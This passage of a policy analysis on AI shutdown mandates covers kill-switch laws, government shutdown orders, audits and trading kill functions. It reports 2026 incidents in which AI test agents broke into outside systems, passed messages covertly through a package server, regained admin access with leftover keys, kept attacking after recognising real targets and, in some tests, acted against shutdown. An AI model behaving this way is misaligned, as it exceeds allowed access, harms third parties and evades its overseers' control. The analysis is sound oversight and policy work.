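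But the company may have been right. If its tests were accurate, Fable 5 added little to what attackers could already get from other models, and the government took a widely used product offline for nearly three weeks to prevent very little harm. The dispute was also about a weak safeguard, and no agent was doing damage at the time. A developer whose agent is attacking a hospital has its own reasons to stop it, including the risk of lawsuits and harm to its reputation. A power to overrule the developer matters most when the government and the developer disagree about how dangerous a model is, and in such cases officials usually know less about the model than the developer does.

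This is an argument for giving officials better information before they need it. Days before the letter arrived, Amodei had proposed that the government be able to block a model that presents unacceptable risks "in light of third-party assessment". An outside evaluator already familiar with Fable 5 could have told officials within a day or two whether other models could do the same thing.

### When an order is justified

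Lisa Klaassen and Kevin Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, warn that lawmakers who want kill switches have left it dangerously unclear who would use them, what they would shut off and when that would be justified. When they wrote in October, six in ten American adults saw at least a moderate risk that AI would someday destroy humanity, according to a poll they cite. Officials who answer to a frightened public may shut down a model on weak evidence, because the public will blame them more for a disaster than for an unnecessary outage.

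The Commerce Department's letter named a group of users, but Anthropic says it gave no specific details of the security concern. Nobody outside the government could tell what standard the department had applied, or whether another company's model would meet it.

California's report, published four weeks after the article, offers a partial answer by tying shutdown orders to catastrophe and loss of control and limiting what they may shut off. The word "catastrophic" could be fairly precise, because state law already defines catastrophic risk as, roughly, more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. "Loss of human control" has no such threshold. An agent that keeps working for ten seconds after an employee presses stop is out of control in a sense, but few people would want the state to shut down a national service over it.

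Supporters of a broad trigger can point to other emergency laws, which often use open-ended terms and rely on quick review to correct mistakes. The U.S. health secretary, for example, may immediately suspend approval of a drug that poses an "imminent hazard" to public health, and must then offer the manufacturer an expedited hearing. In 1977 the secretary used this power against phenformin, a diabetes drug that had caused fatal acid build-up in patients' blood. The comparison is weaker on evidence, because doctors had years of data on phenformin, whereas an official dealing with an escaped agent may have a few hours of logs.

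Even when the trigger for an order is clear, officials still have to decide what to order. Feldgoise and colleagues suggest that they first work out where the incident originates, which intervention would halt it with the least disruption, who controls that intervention and how to contact them, and how to check that it has worked. In June these questions were easy to answer because one company ran the service. If an agent has escaped without its developer noticing, officials may need several companies to intervene at once. An order sent only to the developer could then shut down a service that millions of people use while the escaped copy keeps running elsewhere.

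### Political misuse

A government that can shut down a company's main product can use that power to punish the company. Before June, Anthropic had quarreled with the Trump administration, and the Pentagon had labeled it a "supply-chain risk" after it refused to let the military use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. When the government imposed the export controls, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated them as proof that the Pentagon had been right to throw the company out. Rozenshtein adds that the government reportedly had no plans to impose similar controls on other models with comparable cybersecurity abilities.

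None of this proves that the order was a reprisal. Lutnick's department had a specific report from a credible source, and it lifted the controls within three weeks. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that the government also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, but this was a request, not an order like Anthropic's. Without a published standard, it is impossible to tell whether the government treated the companies differently because of the risks their models posed or because of its relationships with them. Bove notes that fear of another order could also affect Anthropic's sale of shares, so an official may be able to influence a company without using the power.

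One common remedy is to give the power to an agency that the president doesn't control. That is no longer realistic at the federal level, according to Lawfare's *Latest in Cybersecurity & Tech* page, because of the Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter*, a case about the president's power to fire the heads of independent agencies. The president can already fire the Secretary of Homeland Security, who would issue orders under the AI Kill Switch Act, at will. California would face a similar problem because its governor is also a politician. CalMatters describes Newsom as a likely presidential contender in 2028.

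The remaining safeguards would make a bad order hard to defend. The law could require officials to publish their reasons, apply the same test to every model with similar abilities, and rely on an assessment by someone outside the government. A court could then compare a model that was shut down with a similar one that was not, and ask why they were treated differently. Anthropic had reason to resent the power, but it still said that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

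Court review helps less if it is slow. Anthropic had its models back before a court could have issued a final ruling on whether the order was lawful. A temporary injunction is faster, but judges are often reluctant to overrule the government on national security within days, and they would probably be at least as cautious if officials warned of mass casualties. Companies may therefore prefer to settle, as Anthropic did. If an order expired after about a week unless a judge renewed it, officials would have to justify it.

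### The cost of a shutdown

The Washington Examiner's *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026), an opinion piece, argues that a kill switch would cause the disaster it is meant to prevent. The Indian Express' *What is a kill switch, and why is it hard to build* (2026) raises a related concern, that power grids and financial systems are highly interconnected. A shutdown becomes more dangerous as more organizations rely on the same model. Doctors at one hospital can write notes by hand if their note-taking software fails, but if every hospital in a region also uses the same model to schedule ambulances, check prescriptions and answer the phones, a shutdown means they all need extra staff on the same afternoon.

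Hospitals and grid operators may depend on an AI model, which is a strong objection to shutting it down suddenly and completely, but a weaker one to giving a government the power to order a shutdown. An order could exempt hospitals for a day, or disable only the capability that is causing harm. The dependence is also dangerous without any order, because the model could fail for technical reasons, so hospitals and grid operators need to be able to work without it anyway. A government that might order a shutdown has an additional reason to find out which of them can't.

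Exempting defenders from a shutdown order is harder, because attackers can also use a model's ability to find weaknesses in software. The June order took Mythos 5 away from organizations whose job was to find those weaknesses first, and they waited two weeks or more to get it back. If attackers have other models that are nearly as good, as Anthropic's tests suggest they did, a suspension like this can leave the public less safe. Officials should therefore consider which other models attackers could use.

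CyberScoop's *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip's mistakes*, another opinion piece, argues that mandatory kill switches would threaten the security of critical infrastructure. The Clipper Chip was an encryption device, promoted by the U.S. government in the 1990s, that let officials unlock messages. Critics objected that anyone who obtained the keys could do the same. The comparison is only partly fair, since the federal bill would give officials no switch of their own. But an attacker who stole the right credentials could use a company's internal shutdown command to disconnect every hospital that uses the model, so the command needs at least as much protection as the model's weights.

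Customers abroad have the least protection. A hospital in Manchester that relies on an American model has no say in an American shutdown order and no obvious way to challenge it. Mondaq calls this a risk to Britain's national security and economy, and describes governments' legal grounds for shutting down technology as "muddled and fragmented". Britain has comparable export powers under a 2002 act, but they are designed mainly to keep British technology from leaving the country and could not restore an American service. The UK government rejected calls for an AI kill switch in September (Hale, 2026, *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences*), but British users would still lose access to American models if Washington ordered a shutdown.

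## What the ability to stop does and does not prevent

A stop control is useful only once someone knows that something is wrong. In three of the best-documented incidents of 2026, the AI company took between eight days and about three months to discover the problem, so a faster stop control would have changed little. Faster controls could still matter a great deal in an emergency that people spot early.

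### The four steps of a stop

A successful stop takes four steps:

1. Noticing: somebody finds out that a system is doing harm or is about to.
2. Deciding: somebody with authority chooses to stop it.
3. Halting: the command takes effect.
4. Clearing up: nothing keeps running, including helper agents, scheduled jobs and copies on other machines.

A legal duty to be able to stop an AI system mainly covers halting the system and cleaning up afterward. None of the four abilities the AI Kill Switch Act would require helps anyone notice a problem.

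Lawmakers often pair stop requirements with duties that affect whether people notice a problem and decide to stop the system. SB 1047 would have required developers to write down in advance the conditions for a full shutdown. The EU AI Act requires deployers to monitor high-risk systems and to give overseers the authority to act, though people often miss a machine's mistakes even when their job is to catch them. A shutdown order lets an official decide in the company's place, but the official usually depends on the company to report the incident.

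### How delay adds to harm

If a system does harm at a roughly steady rate, the harm before the stop is approximately

H ≈ r × (N + D + S)

where r is the rate of harm, N is the time to notice, D is the time to decide and S is the time the halt takes.

Suppose an online shop's customer service agent starts refunding people who never returned anything, at a cost of $50 a minute, day and night. The refunds cost $504,000 in the week before the accountant notices them on the bank statement, $6,000 in the two hours the manager takes to decide what to do, and $50 in the minute it takes to halt the agent. Noticing a day earlier would save $72,000, while halving the time the halt takes would save $25.

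If the shop has no stop control and its IT contractor needs two days to cut the agent off, the delay costs another $144,000. A control that worked in one minute would save nearly all of that, and it would save the same amount if the accountant had noticed after ten minutes. So a stop control can be valuable even when noticing is slow, provided that the harm is still going on. If the agent had run out of customers to refund after three days, the loss would have been $216,000, and stopping the agent on day seven would have saved nothing.

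Cleaning up can also cost more than stopping. If the shop runs ten copies of the agent and the command reaches only nine, the last copy keeps paying out $5 a minute. If no one notices for another week, that copy will cost the shop $50,400, about a thousand times what the shop lost in the minute it took to stop the others.

The weakest assumption is that harm accumulates at a steady rate. If the harm doubled every day, for example because the agent kept starting new agents, the seventh day would cause about half of the first week's total, and waiting one more day would double the total. Slow halting would then be about as damaging as slow noticing. The formula is most useful for harms that build up evenly, such as wrong payments, and least useful for a single irreversible act, such as publishing somebody's medical records.

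### Three incidents from 2026

The lack of a stop control did not clearly prolong the harm to outsiders in any of the following cases, though OpenAI's response to the Hugging Face attack exposed a weakness in its ability to stop.

| Target | Unauthorized access | When the AI company noticed | When it stopped the activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face (OpenAI agents) | 11 to 13 July | Alert on 19 July, traced on 20 July | Tests stopped by 20 July, last related model version on 29 July |
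| Three organizations (Anthropic models) | From April | 23 July | All cybersecurity tests stopped on 23 July |
| Australian Medicare portal (OpenAI agent) | 19 June, Australian time | August | OpenAI found no continuing access |

### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws when its agents broke into Hugging Face. Hugging Face detected the break-in before OpenAI did. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, the company had by then removed the intruder and rebuilt the affected machines, but it did not know which model had powered the attack. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the incident had affected OpenAI's data. An official who wanted to order a shutdown that week would not have known which company to send the order to.

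OpenAI made the connection only after an alert on 19 July about unusual activity on its own network, although it had received earlier warnings. According to its technical report on the incident, around 26 May an internal team saw an agent using a software package server as a message board, and also saw some forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to a cybersecurity test. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

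That was a failure to decide, because by two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, the staff knew which test was responsible, and nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that they lacked the means to end the test. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) makes the same point about several of the warnings. *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), from the cybersecurity advisory firm IANS, criticizes the company's monitoring and governance.

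OpenAI intervened before the attack. The agents' traffic knocked out the package server late on 4 July, and on 5 July responders discovered that agents had gained administrator access to it. The responders took the server offline and revoked the agents' credentials the same day. Cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July on a rebuilt server, and early on 8 July agents reached the internet again.

The halt on 5 July worked, but OpenAI restarted the tests without understanding what it had halted. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the leaders handling the response did not know about the message board or understand why it mattered, although another team had seen signs of it in May. A duty to be able to stop would not have prevented that restart. A rule on what a company must establish before restarting might have, but the AI Kill Switch Act contains no such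 rule, even for systems the government has ordered shut down.

After the discovery, cleaning up took OpenAI much longer than stopping the tests. In the first hours of 20 July, responders ended six programs that agents had created on OpenAI's servers, removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had made, and disabled 311 storage areas that agents had used for messages. OpenAI reported that it had shut down all work involving the responsible family of models by 23 July. On 25 July, it stopped all training and inference for the main model and the models derived from it. On 29 July, it shut down another, little-used version from the same family.

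The attack on Hugging Face had been over for 16 days by then, so the slow cleanup did not prolong it. But if that last version had been attacking somebody, the delay would have allowed more harm. OpenAI also says it is still developing a tool to find and halt tests across the company by type of agent or task. Even a company with OpenAI's resources evidently had no reliable way to stop everything related to one model.

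The stop probably did reduce the damage to OpenAI itself, because agents were still attacking its internal systems on 19 July. That day, agents from a different model found keys that earlier agents had left behind and used them to regain administrator access. Ending every instance of the first model would not have removed those keys, so cleanup has to cover more than running programs.

Most of OpenAI's remedies shorten the time it takes to notice a problem and decide whether to stop. The company now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of its monitoring picking up worrying activity. If staff who receive a severe alert cannot establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, the company expects them to pause the activity. This reverses the default on 27 June, when staff needed a reason to stop. OpenAI is also building a way to end tests automatically if nobody responds.

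OpenAI claims that its current monitoring, which reads the models' written reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. The claim is plausible, but OpenAI improved its monitoring after studying this incident, so the next one may be harder to catch. OpenAI brought in outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to validate its key findings. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), it asked the research organizations METR and Redwood Research to independently review only the events of 7 to 13 July, which excluded the June alert and the later response. OpenAI's account of those parts is unflattering to the company, which makes it easier to believe.

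### Anthropic's three incidents

Anthropic began checking its own cybersecurity tests because of OpenAI's disclosure. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the review, which began on 23 July and covered 141,006 test runs. That day, Anthropic found signs that models had reached the internet and stopped all its cybersecurity tests. By 24 July, it had identified six runs in which its models had broken into the systems of three organizations. It notified its testing partner and the organizations on 27 July and published its findings on 30 July.

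Anthropic could halt its tests within a day, but it took about three months to notice the earliest incidents, which date to April. The models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, and neither Anthropic nor its testing partner, Irregular, knew this was false. The two victims Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed anything either. By July, the review consisted of reading records of past runs, and a stop control cannot undo a completed break-in.

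In one incident, a model under test uploaded a malicious software package to a public library, where it stayed for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. To limit the damage, a person watching the test would have had to notice the upload, decide to act and halt the test within that hour. Someone would also have had to delete the package, because ending the test would have left it online. The library's own automated security, which was independent of both the model and the company testing it, caught the package quickly and removed it.

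Anthropic acknowledges that monitoring the test logs in real time and checking the internet connections before the tests would have helped reveal the problem sooner. Checking the connections would probably have helped most, because it could have prevented the incidents.

### The Medicare portal

In the third case, an OpenAI agent given the harmless task of researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on documents tabled in the Australian parliament, dates the breach to the early morning of 19 June. OpenAI's security team had recorded it by 12 August, after a retrospective review of billions of agent runs. OpenAI says the agent did not reach any personal health records, and its review found no sign that the agent had kept its access.

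A prompt warning would have helped the victim far more than a kill switch. In August there was nothing to halt, but the portal still had the flaw that the agent had used. OpenAI did not report it until 10 September, 83 days after the breach and 29 days after its security team had documented it. It emailed a public address for cybersecurity tips, and almost 36 hours passed before the agency that runs Medicare saw the message. During those 83 days, anyone else who found the flaw could have used it.

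OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry in October that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before speaking to those affected. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, he also agreed that the breach might not have come to light without OpenAI's email. The company has now informed more than 100 organizations worldwide of incidents with its agents. Its search through past runs uses about 7,000 specialized processors and costs more than $500,000 a day, which suggests how expensive it can be to detect incidents late.

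KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks 'not good enough'* reports Kwon's testimony that OpenAI now monitors models in real time during tests, and that an alarm sounds if they misuse the internet. He said this had allowed the company to alert the state of New South Wales to another hack within 48 hours. It is not clear whether he was counting from the hack or from its discovery, so the comparable delay in the Medicare case is either 83 days or 29. Either way, 48 hours would be a large improvement, though the hack still happened.

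### Stopping a model that does not cooperate

In some tests, models have acted against being shut down, so a stop should work without the model's cooperation.

Anthropic's incidents are a weaker reason not to rely on a model to stop itself. In four runs, Opus 4.7 continued its attack after recognizing in its written reasoning that the target was real. An unreleased research model stopped on its own when it reached the same conclusion, but it had already broken into a company's application. Anthropic warns that three incidents are not a controlled comparison. Even if newer models are better at stopping themselves, a model that misunderstands its situation has no reason to stop. Mythos 5, for example, concluded that the real internet was part of the exercise.

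A stop from outside the model could end the program that runs it, cut its network connection or revoke its credentials, but the controls that do this need protection too. By 19 July, OpenAI's agents had administrator access to a cluster of the company's research computers. An agent with such access might be able to disable the tools that would stop it, whether or not that was its aim. OpenAI advises companies to assume that models may attack the systems that control them. It would be safer to keep the stop controls on separate machines that the agents cannot reach.

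### The case for a mandate

Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, told Roll Call that "no law guarantees" that the companies building the most powerful models can shut one down when it malfunctions or slips out of human control. This was true of American law in July and still is. The EU's stop provision does not apply to anyone yet, and it exempts most testing before a product reaches the market.

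The three incidents support his argument more than they first appear to. The lack of a switch did not prolong the attacks on outsiders, but OpenAI needed nine days after tracing the Hugging Face attack to find and stop the last version of the family of models responsible. The next agents to escape may still be doing harm when their developer notices, and better monitoring makes this more likely. If alerts arrive within 30 minutes but stopping the agents takes nine days, almost all of the harm will happen after the alert.

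Companies also seem slow to prepare without a legal requirement. A survey by the security company Kiteworks, which has an interest in alarming its customers, found that 79 percent of organizations lacked a tested way to shut down an active agent, ITPro reports. The company had predicted only 60 percent.

### Doubts about mandates

Stopping a large AI service may be technically difficult because it runs on redundant servers, often at several sites, so that customers notice nothing when a machine fails. Software detects failed instances and automatically starts replacements, so if an engineer ends one instance by hand, another may take its place within seconds. A stop command therefore has to go to the software that starts the instances and reach every site.

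Infrastructure that keeps replacing whatever engineers switch off makes a stop harder to build. It also strengthens the case for requiring companies to build one in advance, because improvising one would be difficult. Companies already need to be able to withdraw a faulty version of their software from all their servers, and a full stop can use much of the same systems.

The bills in Congress would require each company to be able to stop its own AI systems. Charlotte Wilson of the security company Check Point told ITPro that AI exists at every level, from phones and laptops to data centers, and that "you'd have to find all of it before you could shut it down." Her objection would be fatal to a law that required someone to switch off AI in general, but not to these bills. If one company stopped its systems, phones would still run other companies' models, which would be desirable in most emergencies.

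Wilson's point is stronger when nobody knows which system is responsible. The attack on Hugging Face came from a large number of short-lived environments, and the company logged more than 17,000 events before anyone could identify the developer. Copies that outsiders run on their own machines would be even harder to trace and stop.

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, makes a broader case against the AI Kill Switch Act in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*. He considers it "very unlikely" that the government could use such a bill immediately to deal with cyber intrusions. The three incidents support this view. The attack on Hugging Face lasted about three days, and the United States government could not have ordered OpenAI to stop before OpenAI knew it was responsible. But his argument applies much less to the duty to maintain a shutdown capability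 than to shutdown orders, because a company can use that capability without waiting for the government.

Thierer also warns that regulation could slow American companies down while Chinese ones carry on. Reason compares this with commercial drones, blaming China's dominance on years of American approvals and paperwork. The comparison is weak for a stop duty because drone companies needed permission before they could operate, whereas a developer under the AI Kill Switch Act could release a new model without asking anyone. The developer would have to build the shutdown capability and would face the risk of an order under the Act.

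He claims that a mandate would create "a sort of false baseline of safety", with companies doing only what the law requires when they might otherwise have competed on safety. Darren Guccione of Keeper Security, another security company, takes nearly the opposite view in ITPro. He accepts that a kill switch would not make AI secure by itself, but thinks it would set an emergency baseline that developers have to meet. Customers could then rely on controls they can verify instead of each vendor's assurances.

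Whether a baseline is false depends on what companies were doing without it, and the evidence from 2026 does not suggest that they were competing much to be better at stopping their systems. After the attack, OpenAI was still developing its company-wide tool for halting tests, and Anthropic had gone about three months without noticing its models' earliest break-ins. Steinhauser's organization would presumably say that a weak requirement is better than none.

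Thierer's warning is more persuasive about what regulators would measure. An inspector can ask for a demonstration of a shutdown and time it, but it is harder to check how well staff notice a problem and decide whether to stop, so a law might neglect those steps. OpenAI could have passed a halting test on 26 June and still let the run continue the next day. Regulators could reduce this problem by also asking companies for a log of every serious alert, showing how long staff took to pause the activity or dismiss the alert, and why. The entry for 27 June would have shown that staff had traced the activity to a particular test and let it run.

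## How a developer shows that its stop works

A developer can offer three kinds of evidence that it can stop its system. A document, such as a manual or a shutdown plan, shows that somebody has thought about the problem. But a company with forty servers could write a flawless plan and discover in an emergency that the stop command has an outdated address for three of them. A test shows that the control worked on one occasion. An outside check shows whether the test was fair, for example whether the company tried the command on its busiest servers or on a spare machine.

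AI law so far relies mostly on documents and companies' own tests. Financial regulators have gone further with trading software, after a 2012 failure cost one firm more than $460 million.

### Self-assessment under the EU AI Act

Before selling a high-risk system in the EU, the provider must write technical documentation. According to the European Commission's *Annex 4* page, this must include test logs, signed and dated test reports, and an assessment of the human oversight measures the system needs under Article 14. The maker of the bank's loan agent would therefore have to explain why its stop lets the agent finish the current payment instead of cutting it off at once. But the annex does not prescribe a test of the stop, so a provider could describe the button briefly and report only accuracy tests.

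For most uses in Annex III, including hiring, credit and critical infrastructure, the provider then checks its own work. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control* sets out the steps. The provider:

1. verifies that its quality management system meets the Act's requirements
2. examines the technical documentation to judge whether the system complies
3. verifies that the way it designed the system, and the way it monitors the system after sale, match the documentation

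The developer then signs a declaration of conformity and puts the CE mark on the product. No outsider takes part, and no step requires anyone to press the stop button. A national authority can ask for the file later, but it will usually have reason to do so only after a complaint or an accident.

Biometric systems, such as those that identify people by their faces, are the exception. Under the European Commission's *Article 43*, their providers may assess themselves only if they have applied harmonized standards or the Commission's own substitute, called common specifications. Otherwise they must go to a notified body, an organization that a member state has designated to assess products. If a police force, an immigration or asylum authority or an EU institution will use the system, Mishcon de Reya's *Article 43* shows that the market surveillance authority takes the notified body's place.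 (Both pages give the wording of 2024, and the 2026 Omnibus has since amended the article.)

A notified body also reads the documentation, but it can demand further evidence or tests, and it must run tests itself if the provider's own do not satisfy it. An outside body may therefore test the stop on a face recognition system but never the one on a power grid controller, although a failed stop could do far more damage on the grid. The Act seems to sort systems by how intrusive they are, which is a sensible basis for requiring outside checks on accuracy and bias but a poor one for requiring them on stopping.

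### The draft standard on human oversight

Europe's standards bodies write harmonized technical standards at the Commission's request. Once the Commission has cited a harmonized standard in the EU's Official Journal, the law presumes that a system that meets it also meets the legal requirements it covers. Providers don't have to use one, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Standard setting* explains, but a provider that doesn't has to show by its own reasoning that its stop is good enough. If a provider follows the standard, an authority that finds the stop inadequate has to explain why the presumption should not hold.

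The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) gave the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC until 31 August 2025 to write standards on ten subjects, including human oversight, but the standards are late. Where applicable, they must include testing procedures and "objectively verifiable criteria". That would go well beyond the Act, which contains no criterion for a safe halt.

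The draft standard for human oversight is now prEN 18229-3, though accounts often still give its number as prEN 18229-1. prEN 18229-1 originally covered logging, transparency and human oversight, and the catalogue of ISS, Serbia's standards institute, still lists that scope. Its May 2026 version, CEN and CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), covers only logging. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), from the German standards body, lists the contents of prEN 18229-3.

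Judging by its headings, the draft seems more practical than Article 14. One clause deals with the reaction timeframe, which is not in the Act, another with cases where real-time human intervention is technically infeasible, and a third with overload, a likely problem for someone watching thirty agents. The draft sorts oversight measures into retrospective review, intervention after an alert, and continuous monitoring. Retrospective review would probably be enough for the job-ranking tool, because recruiters can reread the applications before anyone receives a rejection, but it would not be enough for the grid controller.

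The draft's "functional requirements" include separate clauses on disregarding, overriding and reversing an output, and on "safe state transition", which corresponds to the stop button. The four clauses take up about two pages in total, which is probably too short to set criteria for each type of system. Providers may therefore still have to define their own safe states, with the standard specifying what they must consider and record.

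DIN published the draft on 7 August 2026 and took comments until 7 October. The committee still has to deal with the comments, and the Commission then has to assess the finished text and cite it. Article 14 starts to apply to the first companies less than 14 months after the comment period ended. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC (2025) decided as a temporary measure that AI standards could skip their final vote if the comment round went well. Any comments would then have to wait for the next version. If the oversight standard takes this route, it could be published with a gap that an engineer had already pointed out in September, such as the safe-state clause overlooking helper agents.

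If no standard is ready in time, the maker of a face recognition system would have to use a notified body unless the Commission had issued common specifications. The maker of a hiring tool would still do its own assessment, but without the presumption of conformity.

There is also a complaint about how the standards are developed. On 27 November 2026, the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make the process more transparent, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). Transparency matters here because the committee's wording will in practice decide what "a halt in a safe state" means for thousands of products. Reading the draft costs at least €105.20. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2024 that an overriding public interest justifies disclosing harmonized standards, but the draft is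 not yet one.

In the meantime, national authorities have published their own guidance. In its non-binding *Human oversight guideline* (2025), Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, interprets the stop provision as requiring a mechanism to deactivate the system, an associated procedure, or both. The agency recommends a "forced error mode", in which the system is made to produce wrong outputs so that the company can see whether its overseers catch them. It also expects deployers to run acceptance tests.

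One of AESIA's examples, a smart insulin pump, shows why a test of the stop has to continue after the halt. A patient with type 1 diabetes whose pump simply switches off can become seriously ill within hours, so the test has to confirm that the pump falls back to a preset dose or sounds an alarm loud enough to wake the patient.

Tests with real overseers are slow and expensive, and their results may not carry over to another workplace. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes a choice between simple checklists, which may not reveal whether oversight works, and resource-intensive empirical tests. A mechanical stop is easier to test than a person's judgment, so a regulator with a small budget could reasonably accept a checklist for overseers' training but require a timed test of the stop button.

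### Audits and inspections in the American bills

SB 1047 would have required documents, internal verification and an outside check. AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) says that a developer's safety protocol would have had to be objective and detailed enough for a third party to "readily ascertain" whether the developer had followed it. From 2026, the developer would have had to hire an independent auditor every year and give it unredacted material. The lead auditor would have had to sign a report that listed any violations and assessed the developer's internal controls. The developer would have published a redacted copy, and the Attorney General could have seen the rest.

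The developer would also have had to send the Attorney General a yearly statement of compliance, signed by its chief technology officer or someone more senior. The signer would have had to explain how they had verified compliance, including what materials they had reviewed and any tests the statement relied on. An executive who had never seen the shutdown work would have had to sign a statement with almost nothing in it about tests. The statement would have been due only while a model was in commercial or public use or available for it. The audit duty would also have covered unreleased models, like one of the two that broke into Hugging Face.

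The auditor would have had no clear standard to apply, however, because the bill required a "prompt" shutdown without setting a time limit and did not require a drill. If the auditor found that the command took six hours to reach every server, the developer could have answered that six hours was prompt for a service of its size. State regulations on audits might have settled this, but the governor vetoed the bill before anyone wrote them.

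Under the AI Kill Switch Act, federal officials instead check compliance themselves, through audits, operational data, on-site inspections and other forensic reviews, according to Anadolu Agency. It reports that these checks come after an emergency order, when the result matters most but a failure is hardest to repair. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency could require drills in the rule it has to write. It would be odd not to, because the first full test of a company's shutdown might otherwise take place during an attack.

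After a shutdown order, an inspector who sends the service a request from an ordinary account and gets an error learns only that customers are cut off. The model may still be answering the company's own staff or running in its tests. To establish that inference has stopped, she needs records from the machines, preferably including some that the company did not produce, such as a cloud provider's logs.

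### California's verifiers and auditors

California has begun to set up outside checkers for AI but has not decided exactly what they should check. Random Lengths News reports that Governor Newsom signed two laws on this in September 2026. SB 813, by Senator Jerry McNerney, creates a framework for independent verification organizations, private bodies that can assess AI systems and models for safety and risk. AB 1405, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, creates a state registry of AI auditors who assess compliance with state law, and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity. Newsom also ordered agencies that month to carry out both laws faster.

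Neither law gives auditors or verification organizations a shutdown duty to enforce. An auditor checking compliance with state law can ask whether a company has followed the framework it published under SB 53, so the auditor can examine the stop only if the company chose to include one in that framework. A verification organization has more freedom, because a model's safety plausibly includes whether its developer can turn it off.

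The November report's recommendations would supply the missing duty. Companies would undergo independent testing at every stage, from training to deployment, under standards set by the state. According to CalMatters, the report recommends that developers of large systems be required to "demonstrate the ability to shut down models in emergencies". The governor's announcement instead refers to "verified risk-containment protocols" for shutting models down. The two wordings could lead to quite different laws, because demonstrating the ability means actually shutting a model down, while an auditor could verify a protocol just by reading it and judging it sound. Legislators who want a shutdown test should require one in the bill and set a minimum frequency.

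The other difficulty is who pays the auditor. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the AI companies so that the companies will keep working with them. Even if this pressure doesn't lead to false reports, an auditor who wants the next contract may accept a narrow assignment, such as the single week that OpenAI let outsiders review after the Hugging Face attack.

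The report recommends that the state license auditors, revoke the licenses of those that lack independence or expertise, and consider assigning evaluations itself. State assignment would address the problem most directly, because a developer could not replace an auditor that judged its shutdown drill a failure. But the state would need to know which auditors understand large computing systems, and few people understand them without having worked for the companies.

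### Kill functions in trading

In late July 2012, the American broker Knight Capital installed new trading software on its servers in stages, ready for use on 1 August. According to a 2013 settlement order from the U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a technician missed one of the eight servers. That server still held an old function, unused since 2003, and the new software reused the signal that had once switched it on. When the market opened on 1 August, the old function began sending orders without checking whether customers' requests had already been filled.

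Knight was trying to fill 212 customer orders. In about 45 minutes it made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, and it lost over $460 million on the resulting positions. Investors rescued it within days, and it merged with a competitor a year later.

Knight's staff made the problem worse when they assumed the new software was at fault and removed it from the seven servers where it was working, which activated the old function on those machines too. Knight had no written procedure for such an incident, and its engineers searched for the cause while the system kept trading. A rehearsed command to stop all orders would not have required them to know the cause. An internal system had also sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error before the market opened, but nobody had designed these emails as alerts.

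The regulations already required documents. An American rule made brokers' chief executives certify their firms' risk controls every year, and the SEC fined Knight Capital $12 million for violating that rule.

The EU's Delegated Regulation 2017/589, which supplements the EU's main law on securities markets, contains the "kill functionality" that the United Kingdom later kept. What makes it useful as a precedent is the evidence it demands:

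- The firm must assess itself every year and write a validation report. Its risk managers prepare the report, internal auditors review it if the firm has any, and senior management approves it.
- As part of this, the firm must test that its systems and controls, including the kill function, can withstand twice the highest message volume of the previous six months.
- The firm must know which algorithm and which trader, desk or client is responsible for each order.
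- Compliance staff must have access to the kill function or direct contact with someone who does.
- The firm must be able to shut an algorithm down without creating disorderly trading conditions, which is a safe-state requirement in all but name.

The volume test is well chosen, because a kill function is most likely to fail when the system is busiest. The requirement to trace each order would have saved Knight's engineers from guessing. Cancelling unexecuted orders alone would not have helped the firm much, because its faulty server kept sending new ones and the market filled them almost at once. The duty to be able to shut the algorithm down covers that case.

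The rule has not prevented every accident. In May 2022, a trader at Citigroup in London meant to sell $58 million of shares but mistakenly entered an order for a basket worth $444 billion. The bank's controls blocked part of it, but an algorithm sold $1.4 billion of shares across Europe before the trader cancelled the order. When Britain's Financial Conduct Authority fined the bank in 2024, it criticized the lack of a hard block on the whole basket and the slow handling of alerts. The cancellation worked, but noticing the error and deciding to act caused the delay, as in the AI incidents of 2026.

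Trading firms' yearly report is a self-assessment, like the EU's procedure for most high-risk AI. Self-assessment works better in trading because supervisors already watch the firms closely and the rule specifies what the test must cover. An AI regulator could quickly set similar test requirements, but developing close supervision takes years.

### A drill for 1,200 agents

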